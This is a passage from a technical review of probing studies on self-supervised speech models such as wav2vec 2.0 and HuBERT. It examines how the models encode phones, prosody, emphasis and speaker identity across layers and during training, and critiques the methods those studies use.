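Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both started with a best-layer macro-F1 of about 0.18. By 50,000 updates, wav2vec 2.0 had reached 0.75 and HuBERT 0.60, and they later reached 0.83 and 0.76. Each wav2vec 2.0 update used almost four times as much audio as a HuBERT update, so these results don't show that wav2vec 2.0 has the better objective for learning phones.

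At the start of training, layer 1 was the best layer in both models. In wav2vec 2.0, the peak moved to layers 7 and 8 by about 20,000 updates and stayed there. At the end of training, layer 8 scored 0.83, and layers 11 and 12 scored 0.72 and 0.69. HuBERT's best layer was layer 5 in the first stage, which uses acoustic targets, and layer 9 in the second stage, which uses targets from the first-stage network. The average scores for groups of layers changed as follows.

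| HuBERT layers | End of first stage (250,000 updates) | End of second stage (400,000 updates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 5–8 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 10–12 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The lower layers hardly changed, so the second stage did not make phones easier to decode at every layer. No other property in the study, including pitch and stress, moved across layers in a comparable way.

Tanibata and colleagues compared the two networks after 250,000 updates each, and the best layer was still 5 in the first stage and 9 in the second. The second network starts from new random weights, so the first stage's updates do not add to its total. The shift is therefore not explained by the second stage's longer training. A linear probe gave the same two layers, so the shift does not depend on using a nonlinear probe either.

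The exact layer numbers are less certain than the general shift. At the end of the first stage, the best layer led by less than 0.002, and Tanibata and colleagues trained each model only once. They therefore rely on averages for groups of layers, but the averages they report compare 250,000 updates with 400,000, so longer training could partly explain the shift. Results from wav2vec 2.0 are some evidence against this, since its peak stayed in place through more than 600,000 further updates with the same targets.

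Some kinds of phones also gained more than others. In HuBERT, every class rose from between 0.13 and 0.25 after 100 updates to between 0.5 and 0.6 by 10,000. Nasals such as *n* and fricatives such as *s* were highest at the end of the first stage, both at 0.73, and at the end of the second, at 0.82 and 0.81 respectively. Vowels finished at 0.75. Affricates such as *ch* gained the most between the stages, 0.18, and finished at 0.78. Plosives such as *p* and *t*, which block the air and then release it in a burst, gained only 0.02 and finished lowest, at 0.71.

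Tanibata and colleagues suggest that a short stretch of sound is enough to identify fricatives and nasals, while other classes benefit when the upper layers combine information across frames. This makes sense for *ch*, which begins like a *t* and ends like a *sh*. It fits plosives less well, because listeners identify a plosive partly from how the formants move in the neighbouring vowel, so plosives should also have benefited from context.

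### Targets or objective

Tanibata and colleagues changed HuBERT's targets but not its objective. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, varied both the targets and the objective. They trained standard HuBERT and a version with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss for two stages of 250,000 updates each. Both versions used HuBERT's usual targets, with the second-stage clusters taken from the standard first-stage model.

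Changing the loss had no comparable effect. With either loss, the CCA score for phones fell sharply after layer 9 in the first-stage model but not in the second-stage one. For words, the score peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7 in the first stage, and at about 0.66 in layer 9 in the second. Huo and Dunbar also trained wav2vec 2.0 for 500,000 updates, as many as the two HuBERT stages combined. Its scores varied across layers much as those of the first-stage models did, so total training time does not explain the difference between the stages.

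Huo and Dunbar propose that the middle layers form abstractions and the last layers convert them into what the training targets require. Acoustic clusters do not correspond to phones, so the last layers of a first-stage network have to recover acoustic detail that has little to do with phones. Clusters from a middle layer already reflect phones, so the second network can keep phone information through its last layers.

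The second stage also has 500 clusters instead of 100, and neither study tests how that number affects phones. Huo and Dunbar also trained a third-stage model, again with 500 clusters, this time from layer 9 of the second-stage model. Its word scores rose further, so word scores can improve without more clusters, but its phone scores hardly changed.

Six models trained on 831 hours of Dutch speech support the same conclusion. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained two copies each of wav2vec 2.0, first-stage HuBERT and second-stage HuBERT, with different random seeds. They projected the models' vectors onto the directions that best separate the phones, then measured how well the vectors clustered by phone. In both wav2vec 2.0 and first-stage HuBERT, acoustic, phone and syllable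 information peaked in successive layers, and phone information dropped in the last ones. In second-stage HuBERT, phone information stayed high to the end. Its peak was also higher than in the first-stage model that supplied the training targets, so a network can learn more about phones than its targets contain.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues found that the layer profile appeared between 10,000 and 50,000 updates and then changed little, which also agrees with Tanibata and colleagues' results. Around 10,000 updates, most of the linguistic measures began to exceed those of a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on non-speech sounds.

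The two studies differ on how long phone information keeps improving during training. Most of the Dutch models' scores levelled off before 100,000 updates, but Tanibata and colleagues' phone scores were still rising at 650,000. The Dutch tests used recordings of one man, while Tanibata and colleagues used TIMIT, which has 630 speakers, so longer training may mainly help a probe recognise the same phone in different voices.

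*The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing* (Yoo, 2026) seems to contradict Huo and Dunbar's conclusion. Yoo trained small four-layer networks on 11 hours of English speech to children, with ten random seeds for each of two objectives: filling in hidden parts of a mel spectrogram, and picking out the true next frame from a set of candidates. In layer 1, ABX accuracy on Mandarin phonemes fell by 0.016 during training with the fill-in objective and rose by 0.035 with the next-frame objective. After the fill-in training, layer 1 scored 0.708, below the raw spectrogram's 0.731.

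These objectives differ in what the network predicts and in the form of the loss, whereas Huo and Dunbar changed the loss and kept the targets fixed. The two results are therefore compatible, because what a network predicts can matter a great deal even if the form of the loss matters little.

Yoo's experiment also shows the risk of training too few models. One effect that was clear with ten seeds was statistically significant in only 70% of the possible sets of three seeds, although the difference between the objectives on Mandarin was significant in all of them. Huo and Dunbar, like Tanibata and colleagues, trained one model per condition, but the Dutch models make it less likely that their shared finding arose by chance in one run.

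### Phone boundaries

A phone boundary is the point where one phone ends and the next begins. Tanibata and colleagues trained probes to detect whether each frame contains a boundary, counting predictions within one frame of a true boundary as correct. The probes reached most of their final score when the models had been trained for only 100 updates, and by the end of training all 12 layers had an F1 between 0.73 and 0.79. The best layers were early ones, layer 4 in HuBERT and layer 1 in wav2vec 2.0. They conclude that boundaries depend on local changes in the sound, which are available from the start of training.

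The early scores may be due largely to the generous tolerance. Suppose phones last 3.5 frames on average and boundaries fall at random. A rule that marks every third frame, without using the sound, would then have a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.68. Real boundaries are more evenly spaced than random ones, which would raise this score, while pauses would lower it. An F1 of 0.65 to 0.68 after 100 updates is therefore weak evidence that the network encodes boundaries, and the final scores are less impressive than they look.

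Other evidence does suggest that local change matters. A simple way to find boundaries without training a probe is to mark the points where neighbouring frames differ most. According to *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024), this works better on mel spectrograms than on many self-supervised representations. But the paper gets better results from HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 with a hidden Markov model, which also takes into account the kind of sound in each segment.

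The vectors change gradually from one phone to the next. Choi, Yeo and colleagues found that a single frame's vector encodes the previous, current and next phones together, each in a separate set of directions (*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, 2026). They also report that implicit phone boundaries emerge from this structure.

### Soft targets

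HuBERT's targets assign every frame to exactly one cluster, even a frame halfway between two phones. Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues (2026), in *S-JEPA*, replaced these hard labels with probabilities. Their model fits a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, which gives each frame $t$ a probability $q_{t,k}$ of belonging to cluster $k$. The network predicts probabilities $p_{t,k}$ for hidden frames, and training minimises

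$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S}\sum_k q_{t,k} \log \frac{q_{t,k}}{p_{t,k}}$$

where $S$ is the set of frames that count towards the loss. As in HuBERT, the clusters first describe acoustic features and later the network's own vectors. However, S-JEPA updates the later clusters continuously instead of stopping to start a new network. It takes them from whichever of its six layers spreads its vectors over the most directions, and this choice moved from the third layer to the fifth midway through the second phase.

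On held-out speech, more than a third of the network's predictions had over 1 bit of entropy, the uncertainty of an even choice between two clusters. Ioannides and colleagues take this as direct evidence that soft targets preserve ambiguity at the boundaries between sounds. The evidence is weaker than that, because a network trained on hard labels can also spread its probabilities over several clusters. S-JEPA's word error rate was 12.1%, compared with 6.4% for HuBERT Base, but S-JEPA has about half as many parameters, so the comparison does not settle whether soft targets help.

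He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, ran a more direct test. They kept each frame's most likely cluster and its probability, but shuffled the other probabilities among the remaining clusters. If a frame was 60% one cluster and 30% another, the 30% might go to an unrelated cluster. Networks trained on the original targets identified phones better than those trained on shuffled ones, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points with three random seeds. The less likely clusters therefore seem to carry some information about phones, but the effect is small and varies a lot between runs. Part of it may instead come from the noise that shuffling adds to the targets, which the network cannot predict.

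### Phones or phonemes

Phones and phonemes usually coincide, so most of these results would look much the same whichever the models encoded. In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) studied a case where the two differ. The *p* of "peak" is aspirated, meaning that a puff of breath follows it, while the *p* of "speak" is unaspirated and sounds much like the *b* of "beak". The *p* of "speak" therefore belongs with the *b* of "beak" as a phone, but with the *p* of "peak" as a phoneme.

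Martin and colleagues trained one linear probe on each grouping, using recordings of isolated words by a single speaker, and repeated the test for *t* and *d* and for *k* and *g*. Because a probe could succeed at the phonemic task just by detecting the *s* in "speak", they added a third class of other sounds that follow an *s*. Both probes were almost perfect in HuBERT's transformer layers and in the middle layers of a HuBERT trained on sounds other than speech.

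These results show that HuBERT distinguishes the three consonants, but not that it groups them as English phonemes. If the vectors for three sounds form tight clusters that do not lie on one line, a flat boundary can separate any one cluster from the other two. A probe can then learn either grouping from its labels, regardless of which sounds are closer together in the model.

Martin and colleagues made the test harder by keeping only the 16 directions along which HuBERT's vectors vary most. The phonemic probe then did better than the phonetic one in the early transformer layers, and the phonetic probe gradually narrowed the gap in later layers. But the phonemic probe also did better on the untrained network and on the one trained on other sounds, neither of which could have learned English phonemes. Martin and colleagues suggest that their speaker may pronounce the *p* of "speak" and the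 *b* of "beak" less alike than usual. The phonemic probe's advantage on HuBERT could therefore come from acoustic differences.

Other work suggests that the models represent variants of a phoneme separately. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) examined ten cluster centres for each phoneme in the last layer of WavLM. The method would produce several clusters for any phoneme, but the recordings nearest to each centre tended to have similar neighbouring sounds. This is consistent with the codec Mimi, which spreads each phoneme over several tokens.

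*Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs of synonyms. In every layer of all six models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, words that sound alike had more similar vectors than synonyms did. Synonyms were still more similar than random pairs. "Phonetic" here refers to the sound of a word as opposed to its meaning. The result is not evidence that the models encode phones rather than phonemes, since "dog" and "dig" share most of both.

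A stricter test for phonemes keeps a sound the same and changes its context. Human listeners may then hear the sound as a different category, an effect called perceptual compensation. Some earlier studies reported that self-supervised models show this effect without training on labels. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) tests for it with lexical tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words, and urges caution about such claims. It concludes that models may still need supervised training to combine at least some kinds of context with knowledge of phonological categories.

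## Where pitch, stress, tone and emphasis are encoded

Prosody includes lexical tone, stress, accents and phrase boundaries. The words of a sentence determine some of these properties more than others, and speech models encode words as well as prosody. If a dictionary lists the property for each word, a probe can predict it from the word's identity, so the probe's score reveals little about how the model represents pitch or loudness.

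| Property | What it is | Can the words give it away? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute F0 | The pitch of a frame in hertz | Hardly, since it depends mainly on the speaker |
| Relative pitch | Whether a frame is high or low for that speaker | Partly, since some words tend to get higher pitch |
| Lexical stress | The more prominent syllable of a word | Usually, since most words have one stress pattern |
| Lexical tone | A pitch pattern that distinguishes words | Usually, since a dictionary lists each word's tones |
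| Pitch accent in English | A pitch movement that makes a word stand out in its phrase | Partly, since nouns and verbs get more accents than words like "of" |
| Phrase boundary | A break between groups of words, marked by pitch, lengthening or a pause | Partly, since grammar predicts many breaks |

In Japanese, "pitch accent" instead means a pitch pattern that belongs to a word and can distinguish it from another word, much as tone does.

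### Absolute and relative pitch

Suppose one speaker has a median F0 of 120 Hz and another has a median of 210 Hz.

| Speaker | F0 of the frame | Relative pitch |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 Hz | low |
| First | 160 Hz | high |
| Second | 160 Hz | low |
| Second | 250 Hz | high |

A probe for absolute F0 should output the same value for both frames at 160 Hz, while a probe for relative pitch should output opposite values. If a layer subtracted each speaker's median F0 from that speaker's frames, relative pitch would become easier to decode and absolute F0 harder.

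Tanibata and colleagues tested both targets on 9.6 hours of English read aloud by 20 speakers. The true F0 values came from a laryngograph, which detects vocal fold contact through electrodes on the neck. At the end of training, the best layers for these properties and for lexical stress were as follows.

| Property and score | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute F0 ($R^2$) | 0.89 (layer 1) | 0.92 (layer 1) |
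| Relative pitch (F1) | 0.85 (layer 7) | 0.86 (layer 5) |
| Lexical stress (macro-F1) | 0.87 (layer 7) | 0.88 (layer 8) |

Layer 1 predicted absolute F0 best at every checkpoint. In the middle layers, $R^2$ fell to between 0.68 and 0.77 in wav2vec 2.0 and to a minimum of 0.69 in HuBERT. Scores for relative pitch varied little across layers, staying between about 0.80 and 0.86 in both models. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the middle layers convert pitch into a more abstract form.

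An $R^2$ of 0.7 may mostly reflect the difference between men's and women's voices, but the relative pitch scores show that the middle layers also encode when pitch is high or low.

But a good score for relative pitch doesn't prove that a layer adjusts for the speaker. If the F0 values of the two speakers above follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 25 Hz, a rule that labels a frame high when its F0 is between 120 and 165 Hz or above 210 Hz is correct for 96% of their frames. A probe with a hidden layer could learn this rule, which uses no information about the speaker. Testing on new speakers would not rule this out if medians were similar among men and similar among women. Real medians vary more, so the rule would do worse in practice. The differences between layers are better evidence of an adjustment. A probe that relied on hertz alone should do worst in the middle layers, where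 hertz is hardest to decode, but relative pitch is easiest to decode there.

The words can contribute little to the F0 scores. They could help somewhat with relative pitch, for example because pitch tends to fall towards the end of a statement, but Tanibata and colleagues did not measure the size of this effect.

Earlier work had shown that these models encode pitch in some form. *On the Utility of Self-Supervised Models for Prosody-Related Tasks* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2022) used a single linear layer to predict the logarithm of F0 from a weighted mixture of each model's layers. Several of the 15 models did better than REAPER, a standard pitch tracker. But the target values came from another pitch tracker, so the result shows only that the models' predictions matched that tracker's values more closely than REAPER's did. HuBERT Large could also predict pitch one second ahead, with a squared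 error of 0.037, compared with 0.157 for a small recurrent network using spectral features. A model that encodes the speaker's usual pitch would have a large advantage at this task, even if it could not anticipate any rise or fall.

### Prosody during training

Infants respond to prosody before they settle on the phonetic categories of their language. Tanibata and colleagues tested whether speech models also learn prosody before phones, and found that they do not. By 10,000 updates, $R^2$ for F0 was about 0.82 in the lowest layers, but relative pitch improved only gradually. Likewise, the models learned phone boundaries early and phone identity gradually. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the order depends on how abstract a property is, meaning how far it is from what a short stretch of sound directly shows. De Heer Kloots and colleagues had earlier proposed abstractness as an explanation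 for phones, words and syntax, along with the length of time over which a model has to combine information.

Tanibata and colleagues group stress with F0 and boundaries as a cue that is available early in training and in shallow layers, but their results for stress look more like those for phone identity. Both are easiest to decode from layers 7 to 9, and scores for both drop in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, where stress falls to 0.64. Stress improved more slowly than phone identity in HuBERT, reaching 57% of its total gain after 50,000 updates, compared with 72% for phone identity. It improved faster in wav2vec 2.0, reaching nearly all of its gain by the same point, compared with 88%.

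The stress data are also very limited. They consist of 600 recordings of single words, 4.6 minutes in total, from ten speakers who each read the same 60 sentences. Even if the recordings were independent, a score of 0.87 would have a margin of error of about 0.03. With so few speakers and only 15 pairs of words, the true margin is wider. The drop to 0.64 is too large to be sampling error, but the small differences between the models' final scores could be. The timing of stress is also uncertain.

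Without the stress result, the case for abstraction rests on the two pitch tasks and the two phone tasks. These results are good evidence that prosody does not come first as a whole. They are weaker evidence that abstraction is the cause, because Tanibata and colleagues judged how abstract each property is rather than measuring it, and because their boundary test was so lenient.

Tone provides separate evidence that models do not learn prosody first. In *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024) trained one wav2vec 2.0 model on Mandarin and one on English for 85,000 updates, testing them every 5,000. In both models, probes for Mandarin tones improved in much the same way as probes for consonants. Children, in contrast, become sensitive to tones before consonants.

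### Stress and the words that carry it

The 600 recordings come from Sun and colleagues, who chose words such as "permit" that are stressed on the first syllable as nouns and on the second as verbs. The noun and the verb have the same phonemes, so recognising the word isn't enough to identify the stress. In their own ABX test, *X* came from a different speaker than *A* and *B*, so similarity of pitch in hertz didn't help much either.

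They tested 17 models, using each model's best layer, and gave native speakers the same task. For English stress, even the worst model had an error rate of 26%, lower than the listeners' 29%. Listeners did better on the other two contrasts, with error rates of 9% on Japanese pitch accent and 2% on Mandarin tone, compared with 19% and 5% for the best models. Choosing the best layer on the test data favours the models slightly.

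Models' success with English stress may come partly from phones. In four of the 15 pairs, including "project" and "conduct", some speakers weaken the unstressed vowel, which changes its quality. These pairs were the easiest for both models and listeners, whose error rates for individual words correlated at 0.94. In Tanibata and colleagues' stress test, a probe might also use traces of neighbouring words at the edges of each recording, because other speakers in the training data read the same sentences.

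Studies with larger datasets usually control less for differences between words. In *Word stress in self-supervised speech models*, Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz (2025) studied two-syllable words in five languages, from 105,000 words in Hungarian to 523,000 in English. They averaged the frames of each vowel in the multilingual model XLS-R and trained classifiers to tell stressed vowels from unstressed ones. Of the four transformer layers they tested, layer 17 gave the best results in every language.

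The stress labels for Dutch, English and German came from a dictionary. The Polish and Hungarian labels mark the first syllable of every word as stressed, since stress almost always falls there in two-syllable words. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting which vowel comes first. Classifier scores range from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. A classifier that used only the vowel's position in the word would score 1 in Polish and Hungarian, 0.68 in German, 0.64 in English and 0.50 in Dutch.

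Duration, loudness and pitch predicted stress poorly in Polish and Hungarian, yet classifiers trained on layer 17 of XLS-R did about as well there as in the other languages. This would be expected if the classifiers used position in the word, which Bentum and colleagues acknowledge is possible. In the other three languages, a classifier could also learn the stress pattern of each word. The study shows that XLS-R contains enough information to predict dictionary stress, but not that it represents stress itself. The finding that Polish and Hungarian resemble each other has the same weakness, because the same rule produced the labels for both.

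### Tone across languages

In *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models* (2024), de la Fuente and Jurafsky compared an English and a Mandarin wav2vec 2.0, each with 12 layers and trained on about 960 hours of speech. They trained linear probes on single frames and tested them on new speakers. English stress and Mandarin tone were easiest to decode from layer 8 of the model trained on that language, and English pitch accents from layer 9. Absolute F0 was hard to decode from nearby layers, with a low point at layer 7. The two models scored about the same on every task at the output of the convolutional stage, so the advantage of training on the matching language arose in the transformer.

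De la Fuente and Jurafsky conclude that the middle layers encode abstract prosodic categories that do not depend on accurate F0. However, word recognition could produce the same pattern, because they took the tone labels from the written characters and did not control for word identity. They recommend adding this control in future work. Further training for speech recognition improved results for stress and tone more than for accents, which they attribute to better knowledge of words.

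Shen and colleagues controlled for the syllable by splitting about 270,000 Mandarin syllables so that no string of phonemes occurred in both the training and the test data. This kept probes from memorising which tone usually goes with which syllable. Probes on every layer of every model, including models trained only on English or French, still did better than probes on F0 contours or cepstral features. The models therefore encode tone itself to a considerable degree.

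Probes on the text model BERT did worst, but this comparison is less informative than it seems because a Mandarin character usually determines the tone, and the data split prevented the probe from learning that link. Training for speech recognition made tones easier to decode from the Mandarin model and harder to decode from the English one. Tone is necessary for choosing the right Mandarin character but not for recognising English.

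*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, with tone tests in Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai. Tone probes usually scored lower than phone probes, even though there were only four to six tones to distinguish, compared with 38 or more phones. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers for both. The model trained on the test language began to outperform the others at layers 4 to 6, but in most cases its advantage was modest. The advantage was largest for Vietnamese, whose model had 13,000 hours of training data, compared with 1,000 for Mandarin.

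Individual phones are weak predictors of tone in these languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gubian and colleagues measured a dependence between tones and phones of at most 0.05 in Mandarin and 0.18 in Thai, which fits their finding that tones and phones occupy largely separate directions. But a probe could still learn the tones of particular words, because the training and test samples were drawn at random from the same recordings. Models trained on the matching language might therefore have done better because they recognize words better. This is a less plausible explanation for the success of the English and French models, which had not learned Mandarin or Thai words.

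A test that changes only F0 avoids this problem. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* altered the pitch of recorded Mandarin syllables in 14 steps, from a high-falling tone to a low one. Listeners hear an ambiguous syllable as the low tone more often after a syllable that ends high. The vectors of a wav2vec 2.0 model without supervised training showed no such shift, but those of a version fine-tuned for Mandarin speech recognition showed a small one.

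The probe results in this study also cast doubt on high tone-classification scores in general. On natural syllables from complete sentences, the probes reached 99% accuracy in the higher layers. But when the researchers presented the altered syllables in isolation, probes on the tuned model tended to predict the high-falling tone whatever the pitch. Their predictions followed the pitch more closely when another syllable came first. Probes with near-perfect scores may therefore rely more on the surrounding speech than on the syllable's pitch. Another possible explanation is that the isolated syllables were unlike the complete sentences the probes were trained on.

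*Tone recognition in low-resource languages of North-East India* (2025) tested models trained on Mandarin and Vietnamese, and found that recognition was best for Mizo and worst for Angami, which has four level tones. One reason may be that listeners can identify contour (rising or falling) tones from their movement, but level tones only from their height relative to the speaker's range. The study itself suggests that the difference is due to the contour tones in the models' training languages and the greater uniformity of Mizo.

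### Accents and boundaries without words

In *Prosodic Structure Beyond Lexical Content*, Wallbridge, Minixhofer and colleagues (2025) removed the words from the input instead of controlling for them. Their Masked Prosody Model receives only pitch, energy and voice activity, each measured every 10 milliseconds. They normalised these values within each utterance, hid about half of them, and trained the model to fill in the gaps using more than 500 hours of audiobooks. The values can show roughly how many syllables were spoken, but not the consonants that distinguish "seen" from "mean".

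They then trained probes to find accented words and strong phrase boundaries in recordings of radio news. The table gives F1 scores for a linear probe and for a larger one that combines information across the utterance.

| Input to the probe | Boundary, linear | Boundary, larger | Accent, linear | Accent, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, energy and voice activity | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
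| Masked Prosody Model | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| wav2vec | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| HuBERT | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

With the larger probe, the Masked Prosody Model did slightly better than HuBERT, which had access to the full speech signal, though the difference of 0.01 for boundaries is too small to matter. Pitch, energy and timing are therefore enough to find accents and boundaries about as well as probes on HuBERT can. The probes on HuBERT may use different cues, because they could reach a similar score partly by recognising words.

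Words and sound seem to provide different information about prosody. *Prosody Labeling with Phoneme-BERT and Speech Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a text model and a speech model together labelled prosody better than either did alone.

### Emphasis

Cassini, Hain and Ragni (2025), in *Emphasis Sensitivity in Speech Representations*, compared emphasised and neutral versions of the same word in the same sentence and synthetic voice. For each of 3,732 pairs, they subtracted the neutral version's vector from the emphasised version's. Because the word is the same in both, the size and direction of the difference should reflect emphasis.

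They used these differences to predict how much longer the emphasised word was. In layer 7 of wav2vec 2.0, the average $R^2$ was 0.71 over probes that used increasing numbers of the vectors' main directions. However, the neutral vectors alone gave 0.60, even though they come from recordings without emphasis on that word. Most of the prediction may therefore depend on the word and its normal length, with the difference adding less.

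Cassini and colleagues' results only partly support their description of emphasis as a low-dimensional shift that contains little information about the word. Covering 95% of the variance takes 402 directions for the differences between emphasised and neutral vectors, but only 308 for the neutral vectors in the same layer. Word identity was hard to decode from the differences in wav2vec 2.0, but not in HuBERT, where the average accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the neutral and emphasised vectors together.

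*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) directly measured how much the words themselves determine emphasis. The study used audiobook recordings in which an existing program had labelled each word's emphasis from its pitch, energy and duration. The test set has about 90,000 words, each with one of three levels of emphasis. A two-level version of the task only separates prominent words from the rest.

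| Source of the prediction | Accuracy, three levels (%) | Accuracy, two levels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each word's most common label | 62.0 | 80.7 |
| Word timing alone | 65.0 | 83.2 |
| Best text model | 68.8 | 83.3 |
| Whisper's encoder, linear probe | 78.7 | 88.2 |
| Whisper's encoder, recurrent classifier | 84.7 | 91.0 |
| Labelling program, run again | 91.4 | 94.9 |

An accuracy of 80% on the two-level task would not show that a model encodes sound, because the words alone are enough to reach it. The recurrent classifier processes the whole sequence of words and can learn part of the task by itself. With random word vectors in place of a model's representations, it still reached 66.6% on three levels. But sound also clearly helped linear probes. The best one on a text model reached 66.9%, almost 12 points below the one on Whisper. In the speech models, linear probes did best between 54%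 and 72% of the way through the layers.

Some of the test sentences also have a recording by another speaker, so the effect of the reading can be separated from the effect of the words. On 1,906 such words, the two readers' labels agreed 64.2% of the time. Predictions from Whisper matched the labels for the reader in the recording on 80.3% of the words and those for the other reader on 65.8%. A text model, which receives the same input for both readings, matched them on 67.4% and 70.6% respectively. The speech model's predictions therefore follow how a particular person read the sentence, which can't be determined from the words alone.

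The labels are computed from the recordings, which gives speech models an advantage they might not have if the labels were human judgements of emphasis. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis note that nobody has checked the labels for these audiobooks against listeners' judgements.

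## Where speaker identity is encoded, and how it is separated from phones

A voice stays much the same through a recording, while the phones change several times a second. Pitch is only part of what makes a voice recognisable. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined one speaker's F0 with another's spectral envelope, the broad shape that the throat and mouth give the spectrum. They scored the results with ECAPA-TDNN, a network trained to verify speakers. Speech that kept a speaker's envelope retained 79.3% of the original similarity to that speaker, compared with 26.2% for speech that kept only the F0. The envelope also contains the formants, which depend on both the speaker and the vowel.

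### Speaker information by layer

Speaker probes usually take as input the average of all the vectors in an utterance. If each vector were the sum of a speaker part and a phone part, averaging would keep the speaker part and reduce the variation due to phones. Over 100 unrelated frames, the standard deviation of the phone part would shrink to a tenth of its single-frame value. Probes on single frames have a harder task because this variation isn't averaged out.

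Mukhtar Mohamed and colleagues, in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, trained linear probes to identify 40 LibriSpeech speakers from single frames of six trained models' representations. Speaker accuracy varied far more between models than phone accuracy did, and in the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec it was lower than in untrained networks. Accuracy rises through the layers of an untrained network, and they suggest this is because later layers take in more context and so, in effect, average the features over the whole utterance. That would explain why untrained networks do well, but not why these two models in particular do worse. They say only that the variation between trained models may arise because all of them were designed with speech recognition in mind.

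The choice of checkpoint may also matter. The study lists its wav2vec 2.0 model as "base-960h", which matches the name of Facebook's *Wav2Vec2-Base-960h*, a version trained further for speech recognition, a task that requires little speaker information. *Beyond Decodability*, which introduced the encoding probe, also used ordinary linear probes on the base model without this further training, and they identified speakers better from its last layer than from its middle layers. But a model can fall below the baseline without speech recognition training too. Gubian and colleagues found lower speaker accuracy in layers 11 and 12 of a self-supervised French wav2vec 2.0 than in an untrained network.

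*A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on recordings of 1,327 speakers, using a probe with one hidden layer. For 12-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0, this study and others mostly found that speakers are easy to identify from early layers, but their results for the last layers conflict.

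| Study | Vectors | Where speaker information is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gubian and colleagues | Averages over each phone | Layers 2 to 4, and sometimes the last layer |
| Chiu and colleagues | Utterance averages | Layer 3 (84.3%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Utterance averages | Layer 1 (99.3%), with 95.0% in the last layer |
| Huo and Dunbar | Utterance averages, scored with CCA | The final layers |

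The accuracies in the table aren't comparable, because Zhou and colleagues' test had only 20 speakers. On a corpus with 98 speakers, their probe of WavLM was about 97% accurate in layers 0 to 4 and 76% in layers 9 to 12. Speaker information was also more compact in the early layers. When utterance averages were reduced to their 32 main directions, the probe still reached 95.8% at layer 0 but only 62.7% at layer 12.

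In HuBERT, the later training stages reduce speaker information near the output. Huo and Dunbar found that speaker scores were highest in the final layers of first-stage models, with either loss. Speaker scores fell in the final layers of second-stage models and fell further in the third stage, while word scores rose. Huo and Dunbar suggest that refinement would favour words over speakers because the acoustic features behind the first set of clusters already suppress some speaker information, and because each training example contains one voice, so the network never compares speakers directly.

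Larger models can retain speaker information in their later layers. Chiu and colleagues got their best result for the 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 at layer 19, with 96.0% accuracy. In several other large models, accuracy fell in the middle layers and then rose again.

How the information is encoded also changes between layers. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda trained decoders to rebuild a mel spectrogram from one layer's vectors, then gave them vectors from another layer. The rebuilt spectrograms often preserved the words, but preserved the speaker's identity less well. A linear map that removes speaker information from one layer may therefore fail on a distant one.

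### Speaker information in silent frames

Speaker information may also be spread unevenly within an utterance. Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, claim that HuBERT stores it in the frames where nobody is speaking. They divided each utterance into ten fragments and trained a speaker classifier that learned a weight for each. The last fragment, which tended to contain the most silence, contributed most. It still contributed most when they shuffled the fragments before giving them to HuBERT, so its position doesn't explain the result.

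Recorded silence contains the sound of the room and microphone, which could identify the speaker, so inserted silence makes a better test. Feng and colleagues added a silent stretch a tenth as long as the utterance and trained classifiers on one fragment at a time. When the silence came first, the classifiers identified the speaker 49.9% of the time from the silent fragment and 33.7% to 41.6% of the time from each of the ten speech fragments. When it came last, accuracy on the silent fragment was 53.6%. The inserted silence contains no voice, so attention must have brought the speaker information from other frames.

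This is good evidence that silent frames collect speaker information, but "store" is too strong if it implies that the speech frames lack it. Feng and colleagues argue that the silence draws information out of the speech, because the speech fragments scored lower after the insertion. But when the silence was at the end, the scores of six of the ten speech fragments changed by no more than one percentage point. A simpler explanation for why silent frames do better is that they have no phone of their own to encode, which leaves less variation to interfere with a linear classifier. The practical gain was also small, since adding silence raised HuBERT Base's accuracy on whole utterances from 80.7% to 82.4% at best, and a longer silence slightly lowered it.

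### Finding the two subspaces

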